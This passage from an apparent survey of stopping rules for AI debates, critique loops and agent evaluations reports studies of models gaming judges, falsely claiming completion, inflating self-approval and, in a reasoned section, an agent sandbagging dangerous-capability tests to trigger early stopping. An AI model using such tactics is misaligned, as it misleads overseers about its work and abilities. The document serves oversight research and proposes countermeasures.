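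In the final round, 14.6% of the unanimous answers were wrong. This method flags an answer when it keeps more than one option, and it flagged 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the right ones. Sending the flagged answers, about 39% of all the unanimous ones, to a person would leave an error rate of about 4.3% among the rest.

A much simpler rule did almost as well. It acts on an answer only if that answer's average probability is at least 95%. This flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones, which leaves an error rate of about 4.6% and sends about 34% of the cases to a person. Two other rules, with thresholds tuned on known answers, flagged 79.7% and 80.0% of the wrong ones. The conformal method's advantage is that it shows the reviewer which options remain plausible and guarantees how often the right one is among them.

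The averages hide large differences between subjects. In law, the method kept every option with an average probability of at least 0.3%, which left about seven of the ten options on average. It flagged 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also 95.9% of the right ones. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong unanimous answers. The overall rate alone would lead an overseer to expect far more help than the method gives in either subject.

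These flagging rates are for discussions that always run to the final round. The guarantee does not cover stopping at the first round with a single remaining option, and the results suggest this matters. In engineering, answers accepted before any discussion were right 96.9% of the time, and those accepted one round later 96.6%. Answers accepted in the last two rounds were right 84.6% and 70.0% of the time, although the last figure covers only about ten questions.

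The overseer can restore a guarantee by calibrating all four rounds together. If the right option is missing from each round's set at most 1.25% of the time, it is missing from at least one of the four sets at most 5% of the time. Stopping the first time a set contains only one option would then accept a wrong answer on at most 5% of all questions, but more cases would need human review.

With three models and a required average of 95%, one dishonest model can always prevent acceptance by giving the leading answer less than 85%, even if the other two are certain. It cannot force acceptance alone, but it can try to persuade the others. The 469 cases show how easily models can converge on a wrong answer even when none of them is dishonest.

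### A sequential test of agreement

Morandi replaces the requirement of unanimous agreement with the sequential probability ratio test explained earlier. After each round, a judge model reads the latest positions and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely they agree. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Before any discussion, fit one probability curve to scores from discussions that have converged and another to scores from discussions that have not.
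2. After each round, divide the height of the first curve at the new score by the height of the second. This is the likelihood ratio of the score.
3. Add the logarithm of the ratio to a running total.
4. Stop and accept the group's answer if the total reaches 2.94. Stop and report that there is no consensus if it falls to −2.94.
5. If neither happens within eight rounds, return the best available answer and label it as capped.

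Morandi's worked example uses two beta distributions, which are flexible curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With those curves, a score of s adds this amount to the total:

−0.577 + 2.5 × log s − 3 × log(1 − s)

A score of 0.76 adds 3.02, which is above the limit, so a single judgment that the positions agree fairly well can end the discussion after one round. Two scores of 0.65 can also end it. If the curves are right, a discussion that has not converged has about a 0.6% chance of scoring this high in a given round. But participants who know the rule can raise the score by writing answers that sound alike.

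Morandi tested the method with three leading models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The other two methods tested were a vote without discussion and a discussion of exactly five rounds.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
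| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | Vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

With about 200 questions in each test, none of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. On GSM8K, the sequential test used about a quarter as many calls as the five-round discussion, but the simple vote used even fewer and was at least as accurate. On MMLU, 99.5% of discussions ran to the cap, using twice as many calls as five rounds.

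The MMLU result shows that models can agree just as strongly on wrong answers as on right ones. In these real tests, Morandi fitted one curve to discussions that had ended in right answers and the other to discussions that had ended in wrong answers, but the judge's score measured only agreement. On MMLU, the average score was 0.93 when the answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so the score could not separate the two cases. The test was right not to stop early because it had no useful evidence.

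The apparent success on GSM8K depends on weak calibration. Morandi fitted the curves to 40 problems, which at 99% accuracy would normally yield at most one wrong answer, so the curve for wrong answers is probably based on very few discussions. To use this method, an overseer needs many examples of confident, unanimous error and may have to select hard questions to get them.

The test also assumes that each round gives independent evidence, but a model usually repeats much of what it said before. Morandi simulated this by correlating successive scores. With no correlation, the method wrongly declared consensus in 1.5% of the simulated discussions that had not converged. This rose to 4.4% with a correlation of 0.41 and to 6.5%, above the intended 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. The increase is modest, but the simulated participants were not trying to influence the score. Morandi acknowledges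 that an adversarial agent could produce wrong answers that look like consensus, but did not test this.

### Stable scores, learned moderators and trained debaters

Other methods stop when further discussion no longer seems to change anything. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a group of models judge a set of questions and discuss their verdicts. After each round, the method estimates the distribution of accuracy across the group. It stops when the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions has been below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. This can save computation once discussion has stopped helping, but the distribution can also be stable because models keep giving the same wrong answer.

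In Morandi's simulations, a simpler rule that stopped when two consecutive agreement scores were within 0.05 identified convergence 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. The simulation drew each score independently, so stability between scores could not provide any information. The rule may work better in real discussions, but an overseer would need to check this on questions with known answers.

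Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a separate moderator model to decide after each round whether to continue or to stop and give an answer. Training rewarded the moderator for stopping once at least one participant had the right answer, and for then choosing that answer. With two small Llama models as participants, accuracy on MMLU was 67.2%, compared with 64.0% when discussions stopped once the participants agreed. The moderator learned from recorded discussions, so the participants could not learn how to make it stop.

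No published experiment appears to have trained debaters under a rule that ends the debate based on the judge's confidence or the course of the debate. Kenton and colleagues used fixed lengths throughout. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies debaters who know the judge's rule in advance, but each debater in its model acts only once, so debaters cannot influence when the debate ends. This gap is serious because trained debaters find weaknesses in other parts of the process. Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited the judge's preference for long text, and they describe a separate experiment in which critics learned to win with spurious objections. A debater trained under a 95% stopping rule would probably learn to bring the judge to 95% confidence before its opponent could respond.

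To test directly whether debaters learn to win by timing, researchers could train one pair under a fixed length and another under an adaptive ending, on questions with known answers. They would then let some of the adaptive debates continue past their normal end. If the judge often changed its verdict, that would show the debaters had learned to win this way.

### A rule for adversarial debates

Until such experiments exist, an overseer can use an adaptive ending that gives a debater as little as possible to gain from a sudden lead. The following rule combines the suggestions from the short-story debates with a right of reply:

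1. Set the minimum length, the cap and a word limit for each turn in advance. Randomise who speaks first.
2. Consider stopping only after a complete exchange, in which each side has had a turn to answer the other's latest claims. Don't stop in the middle of an exchange, however confident the judge becomes.
3. Require at least two complete exchanges. Use more if the judge is much weaker than the debaters or if the question depends on many separate facts.
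4. When the judge's confidence reaches the threshold, give the trailing side one more turn and ask for its strongest unused argument. The leading side may answer that argument but may not introduce new evidence. Stop only if the judge is still above the threshold and still favours the same answer.
5. If the debate reaches the cap without meeting these conditions, send it to a person or to a different judge. Don't award it to the side that happens to be ahead.

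The ban on new evidence in the last reply is necessary because someone must speak last. The overseer can enforce it by deleting new claims before the judge reads the reply. A concession should count as strong evidence but not end the debate automatically, because a debater can abandon a correct answer, as the models in cooperative discussions often did.

In the earlier debate about a holiday, a judge could have felt sure at three different points, but this rule would not have ended the debate at any of them. Alice could still answer Bob's point about the expedited passport, perhaps by showing that even two weeks is too long, and Bob could reply. If the judge were still confident enough in Bali after that, the debate would end.

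The overseer can choose the minimum length and the threshold by running full-length debates on questions with known answers and testing different stopping rules on the transcripts. These settings will need revision if later debaters learn to exploit them. The overseer can also check what share of debates reach the cap. If nearly all of them do, as in Morandi's MMLU test, lowering the threshold would only mean deciding debates by an uninformative score, and the overseer should improve the judge instead.

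## Deciding when a critique loop ends

After each round of criticism and revision in a critique loop, a stopping rule determines whether the new draft goes back to the critic or is released as the final version. Unlike debates, where each side gains by exposing the other's errors, most critique loops have no opponent with that incentive. The author model benefits from approval, and the critic usually loses nothing by approving a faulty draft.

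The rule for ending a critique loop can hide a failure. In *SciDER* (2026), a system that automates data-based research, the loop ends when the critic passes the work or when the agent has used up its retries, which default to two. An overseer who learns only that the loop ended doesn't know whether the critic accepted the work.

### Four weak signals of completion

Unless the budget runs out first, a critique loop commonly stops when the author declares the work done, the critic has no more objections, the text stops changing, or the score passes a set threshold. An author model can produce most of these signals without fixing anything.

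An author can declare its work complete without completing it, and some judges reward the declaration. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained against a judge that scored answers by a rubric. The model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when a required derivation or explanation was missing. The mean score was 0.83 out of 1, but it fell to 0.42 when the judge regraded the answers under instructions not to reward such claims alone.

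A critic's silence is evidence only about faults the critic could have noticed. In *Artificial Organisations* (2026), the critic deliberately has no access to the source documents, so it can't excuse an unclear passage by assuming that the sources support it. This makes it a stricter reader, but its approval is no evidence that the draft matches the sources, so that needs a separate check. Critics can also be too reluctant to approve. In the experiment by Shrivastava described earlier, a rule that waited for the critic's approval saved no tokens because the loops ran to the six-round limit.

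### How a passing score becomes a target

The critic in *Artificial Organisations* gives each draft a score from 0 to 100 and typically returns it to the author if the score is below 85. A threshold like this has the same weakness as a repeated significance test, because every round gives a weak draft another chance to pass.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026) found in *PaperAnchor* that when Claude Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 reviewed an unchanged research paper twice, the two scores differed by about four to five points on average. Random errors with a standard deviation of 4 would produce roughly this difference. If a critic with such errors would give a draft 80 on average and the passing score is 85, the draft has an 11% chance of passing one review. Over six rounds of cosmetic changes, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once. The overseer can fix this by averaging several fresh reviews of one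 final draft. With four reviews, the chance of passing falls to 0.6%.

Averaging scores doesn't help when the critic consistently overrates something, such as a confident tone. The author reads the comments and scores, and revisions that exploit the critic's preferences survive. The drafts that pass the bar are then the ones that suit this critic, whether or not they are good.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts. The model answered school arithmetic problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned to produce answers that it would approve. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. It approved about 96% of right answers both before and after training, but its approval of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. The likelihood ratio of an approval therefore fell from about 1.5 to 1.07,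 which made approval almost worthless as evidence that an answer was right.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without reasoning. The possible damage depends on accuracy:

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false approval rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

The gap can't exceed the proportion of wrong answers. When the model reasoned step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 percentage points. Critique loops don't normally retrain the author, but Zhou found the same pattern without training when a judge selected the best of many candidate answers.

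Adding more critics helped little. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to approve. Having the judge answer first helped much more. A judge that Zhou told to recompute the answer while looking at the proposed one approved 72% of wrong answers, but one that had to commit to its own answer first approved 1.2%. This remedy requires a judge that can do the task. A judge that answers independently can't approve wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself, but that limit offers little protection on work beyond its ability.

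### Whether scores and quality diverge over rounds

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that measured this divergence directly. The researchers gave 23 college application essays to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each loop, the same model acted as both author and judge for five rounds. Three people scored each version with the judge's rubric, and nobody scored two versions from the same loop.

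With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only rubric category in which the human scores also kept rising. Another copy of the model, which read each essay without the loop's history, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores was also not statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The shared history seems to have caused much of the inflation, which is a reason to use a critic with no memory of the loop. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

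Results from 2026 are mixed. Nguyen and Bagci had models revise research papers for four rounds, keeping the highest-scoring of three candidates each time. With Haiku as the author, the in-loop score rose about 6 points out of 100. But when the loop's own reviewer and a stronger model each reviewed the first and last drafts afresh, neither found a reliable gain. The proportion of wrong numbers showed no consistent rise, so the papers didn't become less accurate. Most of the apparent improvement probably came from repeatedly selecting high scores.

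*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a more lasting improvement. Its system revised 30 rejected or borderline conference papers over five rounds and could run new experiments. The loop's reviewer, which had no memory of earlier drafts or scores, gave the original papers an average of 5.37 and the best revision of each an average of 6.53. A separate AI reviewer, whose comments never reached the system, gave averages of 5.50 and 6.15. Both gains are somewhat too high because they use each paper's best score. But the separate reviewer's scores also rose over successive rounds, so the system was not merely tailoring the papers to the loop's reviewer.

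This may be because the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. Similarly, in *HLER* (2026), a system for economic research, clarity rose by 2.1 points out of 10 and novelty by only 0.3, although the loop's own reviewer gave these scores. More rounds can supply missing evidence if the author has a way to get it, but they are unlikely to rescue a paper whose main idea is weak.

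Extra rounds can also make work worse. In an example from *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model kept refining its answer with no check on whether each version was better, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. An overseer can detect both problems by having a reviewer from outside the loop compare early and late drafts without knowing which is which.

### Stopping when the text stops changing

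Shrivastava's semantic early stopping measures changes in meaning rather than wording. A separate model turns each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between successive drafts is:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their embeddings

The distance is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction. The full method stops as soon as any one of four conditions holds:

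1. The critic approves the draft.
2. The distance has stayed below 0.06 for two consecutive rounds.
3. After a warm-up period, the quality score is no higher than in the previous round.
4. The loop has reached its maximum number of rounds.

Shrivastava proves that the loop always terminates. The round counter rises by one each round, and no setting can switch off the fourth condition, so even an author that tries to keep the loop going can't exceed the limit. The proof doesn't show that the drafts converge on a stable or correct answer.

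An earlier version of the project included a claimed proof of convergence, which Shrivastava withdrew because nobody has shown that a language model must bring successive drafts closer together. Convergence is now a conjecture with some support from the data. The distance between drafts shrank on average, but shrank steadily in only about 5% of the loops.

The 38% saving reported earlier came from a version that used only the second and fourth conditions. The full method stopped after 2.4 rounds on average but used 129% more tokens than always running six rounds, because a judge had to score every draft. Returning the first draft saved 86%. Its average quality was 0.70, compared with 0.67 after six rounds, but the difference could be due to chance. Stopping early was safe here largely because revision wasn't helping. The questions had short answers, so the saving may not carry over to long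 reports.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft of each loop in hindsight would have given an average score of about 0.785. Part of that advantage is luck in the scoring, but the result suggests that some loops produced a better draft than the one they returned. Neither the distance nor the quality score was a reliable way to identify the better draft.

If the author ignores a criticism and returns the same draft, the embedding distance between the two drafts is zero even though the author has fixed nothing. A small but serious error may also barely affect the embedding. Nguyen and Bagci give the example of a revision that changes an accuracy of 81.8% to 84.8% in a sentence that otherwise reads well.

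In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) asked models to improve their answers over 12 turns. Code tended to grow longer with little change in meaning, while the proportion of programs that passed their tests often fell sharply. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4 started with a 90% pass rate, and the strongest models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Each model saw only its previous output, without the original task, so a normal loop would probably do less damage. In mathematics, answers changed little at first, but a small Llama model's accuracy eventually rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Stopping when the text was stable could therefore have preserved broken code or cut off a late improvement.

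The similarity test in *AstroReview* favours an author that changes little, because high similarity helps to end the loop. Yet the paper presents the test as a way to "force substantive changes before the process can finish". It would be better to use high similarity to trigger a check of each criticism, and to end the loop only if the author has fixed each fault or the authoriser has accepted a reason not to.

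### Requiring evidence before completion

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes evidence-carrying termination, under which an agent can finish only by showing how recorded evidence supports every required part of its answer. The method uses three documents:

- The contract lists the required items, the calculations allowed for each, and the subject and period that the evidence must cover. The agent cannot write or change it during the run.
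- The ledger records what each tool call returned, whether it succeeded and what it covered.
- The certificate is the agent's request to finish. For each item, it gives a value, the supporting ledger entries and the calculation that connects them.

An ordinary program then compares the documents. Its result depends only on their contents, so the same three documents always produce the same decision. The program makes the following checks:

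1. The certificate matches this task and this ledger.
2. It covers every required item and adds nothing forbidden.
3. Every cited entry exists, records a successful tool call and covers the right subject and period.
4. The contract allows each calculation, and repeating it gives the stated value within the permitted tolerance.

If any check fails, the program returns "continue" with a reason. It also returns "continue" if the program itself has an error.

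Liu first tested recorded answers to 36 synthetic tasks, each with eight deliberately faulty versions. Evidence-carrying termination accepted none of the 288 faulty versions, while the critic core, the completion test from an existing agent system, accepted 252, or seven of the eight for every task. This difference exaggerates the advantage over a careful model critic, because the critic core decided all these cases through fixed shortcuts. A language model that read the full record accepted only 56 faulty versions, but it also refused 18 of the 36 faultless answers, whereas evidence-carrying termination refused none. Liu designed the faults to match the contract's requirements, which gave evidence-carrying termination an advantage.

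The second study is more informative because the agents could continue working after a refusal. Liu ran 22 new tasks three times each from an incomplete state. Evidence-carrying termination ended none of these 66 runs prematurely without support, while the critic core with its usual controller, which allows one recovery attempt, ended 40 that way. Liu also included 66 runs that started with all the necessary evidence. Across all 132 runs, evidence-carrying termination reached a supported answer in 97 and the usual controller in 92, so refusing unsupported answers didn't reduce the number of supported ones.

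Each run took an extra 0.9 decision turns, 4,653 tokens and 2.3 seconds, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. These increases could be larger for a longer task with more evidence, and the agent still has to find that evidence.

These results depend on synthetic tasks, a trusted contract and a trusted ledger. If the contract omits a requirement, the program can't enforce it. An untrustworthy recording system could create a ledger that is consistent but false. The method also accepts only calculations from a fixed list, so it can't determine whether an argument is persuasive or a research idea is important.

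Nguyen and Bagci tested a related check on papers from eight real research repositories. For every number, the author supplied a short piece of code that recomputed it from the raw data. The researchers planted up to six errors in each of 24 drafts and asked Sonnet to revise them. On average, 3.1 errors per draft remained with no check and 3.0 when Sonnet could choose whether to use the check. When the check ran automatically after every edit, none remained. All the planted errors were in numbers whose code was already correct, which is the easiest case. In a separate sample, the check missed a count of 14 that should have been 12, because the code counted something slightly different from what the sentence described.

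A fresh reviewer gave these drafts average scores of about 26 to 28 out of 100 whether or not they still contained the errors, so a passing score would not have helped find them.

### A report with a missing item

Suppose an overseer requires an agent to report the number of runs in a safety test, the number of failures, the overall failure rate and the failure rate in severe cases. The test had 400 runs and 12 failures, an overall rate of 3%. Forty of the runs were severe cases, and 6 of those failed, a rate of 15%. The agent leaves out the failure rate in severe cases.

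The critic gives the first draft 78 and asks for a clearer explanation. The author improves the wording, and the second draft scores 86, above the threshold of 85. The critic has no more objections, the next version is almost identical, and the author declares the report complete. All four are weak signals that the loop should stop, and they are all present even though the report still omits its most important number.

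Real AI reviewers can be this lenient about missing evidence. When Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table from research papers, Opus 5.5 lowered its score by about 6 points out of 100, Sonnet by about 2.5 and Haiku not at all.

An evidence check treats the possible submissions as follows:

| Submission on severe cases | Result of the evidence check |
|---|---|
| No figure | Continue: a required item is missing |
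| 3%, citing all 400 runs | Continue: the evidence covers the wrong cases |
| 12%, citing the 40 severe runs | Continue: 6/40 is 15% |
| 15%, citing the 40 severe runs | Complete, if the other items also pass |
| No figure because the records are unavailable | Continue, until the controller reports that the task is blocked or out of budget |

The list of required items is essential. When Liu removed the coverage check, the rest of the method accepted all 36 answers that were missing an item. In this example, the program would also accept the three-item report if the overseer had forgotten to require the rate in severe cases. A critic can look for omissions in the contract before the work begins, when the author has no draft to defend.

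### Choosing the stopping rule

An overseer can reduce these problems by making the following choices in order.

1. Separate the author from the authoriser, the person or process that can accept the work. The author may request completion but should not be able to grant it. Macedo examined 50 published loop designs and found that 78% used a single agent, while only 18% had separate agents to do the work and check it. The authoriser also needs the power to reopen a run. As Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, point out, an instruction in the agent's prompt can't do this once the agent has stopped. In one of their runs, an outside monitor rejected a result that looked finished and required another search. The final answer was still the original baseline, but the agent had ruled out more alternatives.

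2. Fix the completion criteria before the first draft. Use a program for anything it can check, such as required items, calculations and software tests, and use a model's judgement only for what remains. Test the critic on examples that nobody used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

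3. Run the required checks automatically on the exact version that the overseer will receive. *Adversarial Review* (2026), which sets out a procedure for reviewing code, requires a new review after every edit, because approval of one version doesn't carry over to the next. Even a late correction to the wording can introduce an error. Choosing among many versions by their test scores creates a further selection problem, which belongs to the evaluation of agents.

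4. Record "finished" and "out of budget" as different endings. "Finished" should mean that the final version met every criterion, and the record should include the evidence. A run that used up its budget should return its latest draft with a list of the criteria it has not met. Macedo's labels for blocked and stalled runs are also useful, because a missing file and an author that makes no progress call for different responses.

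5. Never count reaching the cap as success, even if the last draft looks good or its score is just below the bar. The overseer can extend the budget under a rule set in advance, send the draft to a person or reject it. If a person accepts an incomplete draft because it is still useful, the record should show an exception and leave the loop's result as "out of budget".

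## Deciding when an evaluation of an AI agent ends

An evaluation of an AI agent involves three decisions about stopping. The evaluator decides when to stop sampling tasks and when to cut off a single attempt. The developer decides when to stop retesting and publish a score. Making one decision carefully doesn't make up for a mistake in another. For example, an evaluator can run every task to its natural end and still receive only the luckiest of 20 tests that the developer ran in private.

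### Stopping when the score is precise enough

AISI's optstop ends testing when the credible interval for a score is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. In Pilditch's main experiment, each evaluation had about 200 questions, with ten attempts planned for each. As the results arrive, optstop fits a statistical model in which every question has its own success rate and these rates vary around a group average. Testing ends once the model's 97% credible interval for that average is less than 5 percentage points wide. Optstop can also stop repeating a single question when that question's own interval is narrow.

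Pilditch let nine evaluations run to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so the early and full scores came from the same run. The savings of 57% to 97% reported earlier averaged 81%. The score at the early stopping point differed from the full score by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most. Pass/fail evaluations saved 59% to 84% of trials, and those with continuous scores saved 93% to 97%, because a continuous score carries more information than a pass or fail. The nine evaluations consisted of exam questions, mathematics problems and writing assignments, and none used agent tasks.

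A score precise enough to report may be too imprecise for choosing between two agents. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions*, replayed completed public benchmarks to find what share of the tasks would have shown which of two agents scored higher. A share counted as enough if wrong verdicts in either direction stayed within 5%, the tasks covered the benchmark's main groups, and at most a quarter of comparisons remained unresolved. The share needed was 15% for AppWorld, where agents operate apps, 25% for tau-bench, where they use tools while talking to users, and 90% for SWE-bench Verified, where they repair software. On the related SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough.

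Pilditch found that early stopping preserved the ranking of three model settings, but their scores were about 27 and 34 points apart. An overseer choosing between similar agents should base the interval's width on the smallest difference that would change the decision.

### What the interval guarantees

Pilditch justifies stopping at any moment with the stopping rule principle, the Bayesian argument discussed earlier. The guarantee covers only the width of the interval, and Pilditch calls the threshold a precision target, not a guarantee of accuracy. In one simulation, intervals that were supposed to contain the true rate with 94% probability did so only about 80% of the time, so an overseer who relied on the 94% figure would be wrong about three times as often as expected.

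Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a confidence sequence instead, so the stated probability holds whenever the evaluator stops. They also try to save questions by using the records of older models to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. The evaluator can then ask informative questions more often. Each answer gives an estimate of the model's average score:

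estimate = average prediction + (result − prediction)/(number of questions × probability of choosing this question)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by the probability of choosing the question corrects for asking some questions more often than others, so bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. With 1,000 questions chosen with equal probability, a correct answer to a question with a predicted success rate of 40% adds 0.6 to the average prediction. If that question had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen, the same answer would add 6. Because of such large swings, the evaluator has to bet cautiously, so the interval narrows more slowly. In some of Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than their more elaborate rules.

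An overseer can combine the two approaches by using optstop to decide when to stop and reporting a confidence sequence at that point. This is valid only if the tasks come in random order and repeated attempts at one task don't count as separate tasks. The reported interval will usually be wider than optstop's.

An exact guarantee also requires more data for some kinds of score than for others. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) evaluated poker agents and corrected the result of each hand for luck, such as being dealt good cards. With an approximate confidence sequence, uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones to reach the same precision. With the stricter method that exact guarantees require, they needed only 1.37 times as many. Most of the benefit of the correction disappeared because the stricter method has to allow for the largest possible win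 or loss in a hand, even if it almost never happens.

### Why stopping on precision causes less bias

A rule that stops on success ends the process when luck has raised the score. A rule that stops on precision would have no such preference if the width of the interval didn't depend on the score. For pass/fail tasks it does depend on it slightly, because results near 0% or 100% vary less than results near 50%. If a 70% agent has a lucky run, the interval therefore narrows a little sooner, and testing may end before later results correct the score. For independent tasks, the average bias is approximately:

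bias ≈ (2 × true pass rate − 1)/average number of tasks

If an evaluator tests an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks until the standard error is 5 points, the test will take about 84 tasks and the score will be about half a point too high on average. For an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks, the score will be correct on average. In the earlier 100-task evaluation, which stopped as soon as an agent passed, the 50% agents that passed had an average score of 66%. Pilditch pooled the nine evaluations and estimated that early stopping had an effect of 0.03 points on the score.

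Stopping at a favourable result reintroduces the problem, even if the evaluator watches an interval. Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard on which new entrants had no real advantage. An evaluator who watched an ordinary confidence interval and stopped as soon as it was favourable declared an advantage 61% of the time. Confidence sequences calculated at the same stopping points overturned essentially all of these false claims.

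### An agent that fails on purpose

Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, so a low score favours the developer and possibly the agent. We can infer from the stopping rule how an agent could exploit this, but the following argument is not an experimental result.

An agent that deliberately fails most tasks produces consistent results, which give a narrow interval. The number of independent trials needed for an interval of a given width is proportional to the pass rate multiplied by the failure rate. An agent that could pass half the tasks but deliberately passes only 5% would need about a fifth as many trials. Optstop would report a precise estimate of a score that is a poor measure of the agent's ability.

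Early stopping doesn't cause this error, because a full-length test would give the same low score. But it removes the later trials, in which the agent might have accidentally revealed what it can do.

Optstop has a safeguard that partly addresses this. When estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. Pilditch tested this on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the multiplier, testing ended after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, testing continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. An agent that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 30% chance of never succeeding in 120 independent trials, but only about a 0.01% chance in 910.

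However, this experiment applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, instead of the default 1%. An estimate of 2.7% is above the default threshold, so the standard settings might have allowed the early stop. With those settings, an agent that aims for 5% would also avoid the safeguard, while one that fails everything would trigger it.

Pilditch requires a random task order and exchangeability, which means that any order of the same results would be equally probable. Random order prevents a developer from putting the easiest or least revealing tasks first. Optstop's documentation recommends shuffling, but the testing software does not do it by default. Pilditch warns that changes in the model during testing threaten exchangeability, and an agent that remembers earlier tasks could cause such changes deliberately. Starting every attempt without memory of the others helps prevent this. But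 an agent that fails every dangerous task in the same way satisfies both conditions. Hsu and Shekhar's method similarly assumes that each question has a fixed probability of a correct answer, but it does not assume that the model is trying its best.

In tests for dangerous abilities, an overseer can set a minimum number of trials based on the lowest success rate that would matter. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the overseer needs 299 independent attempts if the success rate is 1%, and 598 if it is 0.5%. Each important group of tasks needs its own minimum, because an agent with a low average success rate can still perform well on one type of task.

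### Choosing among several versions

Developers often test many versions of an agent and keep the best. If eight unsuitable versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 34% chance that at least one passes. The risk grows when an agent improves itself in rounds, because every round produces more versions to test.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, introduce BranchCert, which controls the error for a whole batch of versions and across successive rounds. It compares each candidate with the current version, called the parent, on a fixed set of tasks:

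1. Before the round, the evaluator lists the candidates and sets the required results, such as a gain of at least 2 points in mathematics and a loss of at most 2 points in general knowledge.
2. BranchCert draws a random order for the tasks and tests every candidate in that order. Each of the parent's results serves all the comparisons, so the evaluator pays for it only once.
3. As results arrive, BranchCert uses the betting method described earlier to calculate a range for each candidate's final difference from the parent. The range allows for the fact that the set of tasks is finite, and it shrinks to the exact difference once the evaluator has run every task.
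4. BranchCert accepts a candidate when all its ranges meet the requirements and excludes one when any range falls below them. If it excludes every candidate, the verdict is that none is better. If the budget runs out first, the round is undecided and the parent stays.

The permitted error is split equally between wrongly accepting a candidate and wrongly concluding that none qualifies. With eight candidates and a 5% limit, each unsuitable candidate can have at most a 0.31% chance of being accepted. In the betting game, the evidence for a candidate must turn $1 into $320, compared with $40 if there were only one candidate.

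Successive rounds also share one error limit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the first round could use 3.0 percentage points of the 5% limit, the second 0.76 and the third 0.34. The allowances keep shrinking so that their sum never exceeds 5%, however many rounds follow. By the eighth round, a candidate's bet would have to reach about $34,000, compared with about $530 in the first. Because winnings multiply, the difficulty of reaching that amount depends on its logarithm, which is only about two thirds higher than in the first round.

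The main experiment used six series of eight rounds in which a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrote its own instructions. Each round had eight candidates and 3,000 tasks, so a full test of one round would have taken 27,000 scores. An exact rule, which stops only when the unread scores could not change the verdict, read 39.9% of them. BranchCert read 23.2% when it used only the current round, and 19.4% when it also used earlier rounds to predict each difference and bet only on the prediction errors. It gave no wrong verdict in 384 replays.

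Wang and colleagues compared this with simpler rules on the same recorded rounds:

| Rule | Scores read | Correct verdicts | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchCert with predictions | 19.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Random tasks, same number as BranchCert | 19.3% | 78.9% | 16.9% |
| Small test of 3 tasks | 0.2% | 38.5% | 57.8% |
| Small test of 10 tasks | 0.6% | 19.3% | 78.6% |
| Small test of 30 tasks | 1.9% | 21.9% | 77.1% |
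| Small test, then all tasks for those that pass | 18.0% | 89.6% | 0% |

The small tests accept the first candidate that beats the parent on a few mathematics tasks without losing on the control tasks. The three-task test probably wrongly accepts fewer candidates than the larger ones because more candidates tie with the parent, and a tie counts as failure. Testing survivors on all tasks prevents wrong acceptances, but it missed a suitable candidate in 40 of the 56 replays that had one.

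The error guarantee requires a random order. On a separate set of public benchmark results, BranchCert read fewer scores with a fixed order than with a random one, but its verdicts were wrong 20.8% of the time instead of 0.5%. Wrong predictions are less dangerous. When Wang and colleagues supplied predictions with the opposite sign to the true differences, BranchCert read 5.8% more scores than with no predictions, but its verdicts stayed correct.

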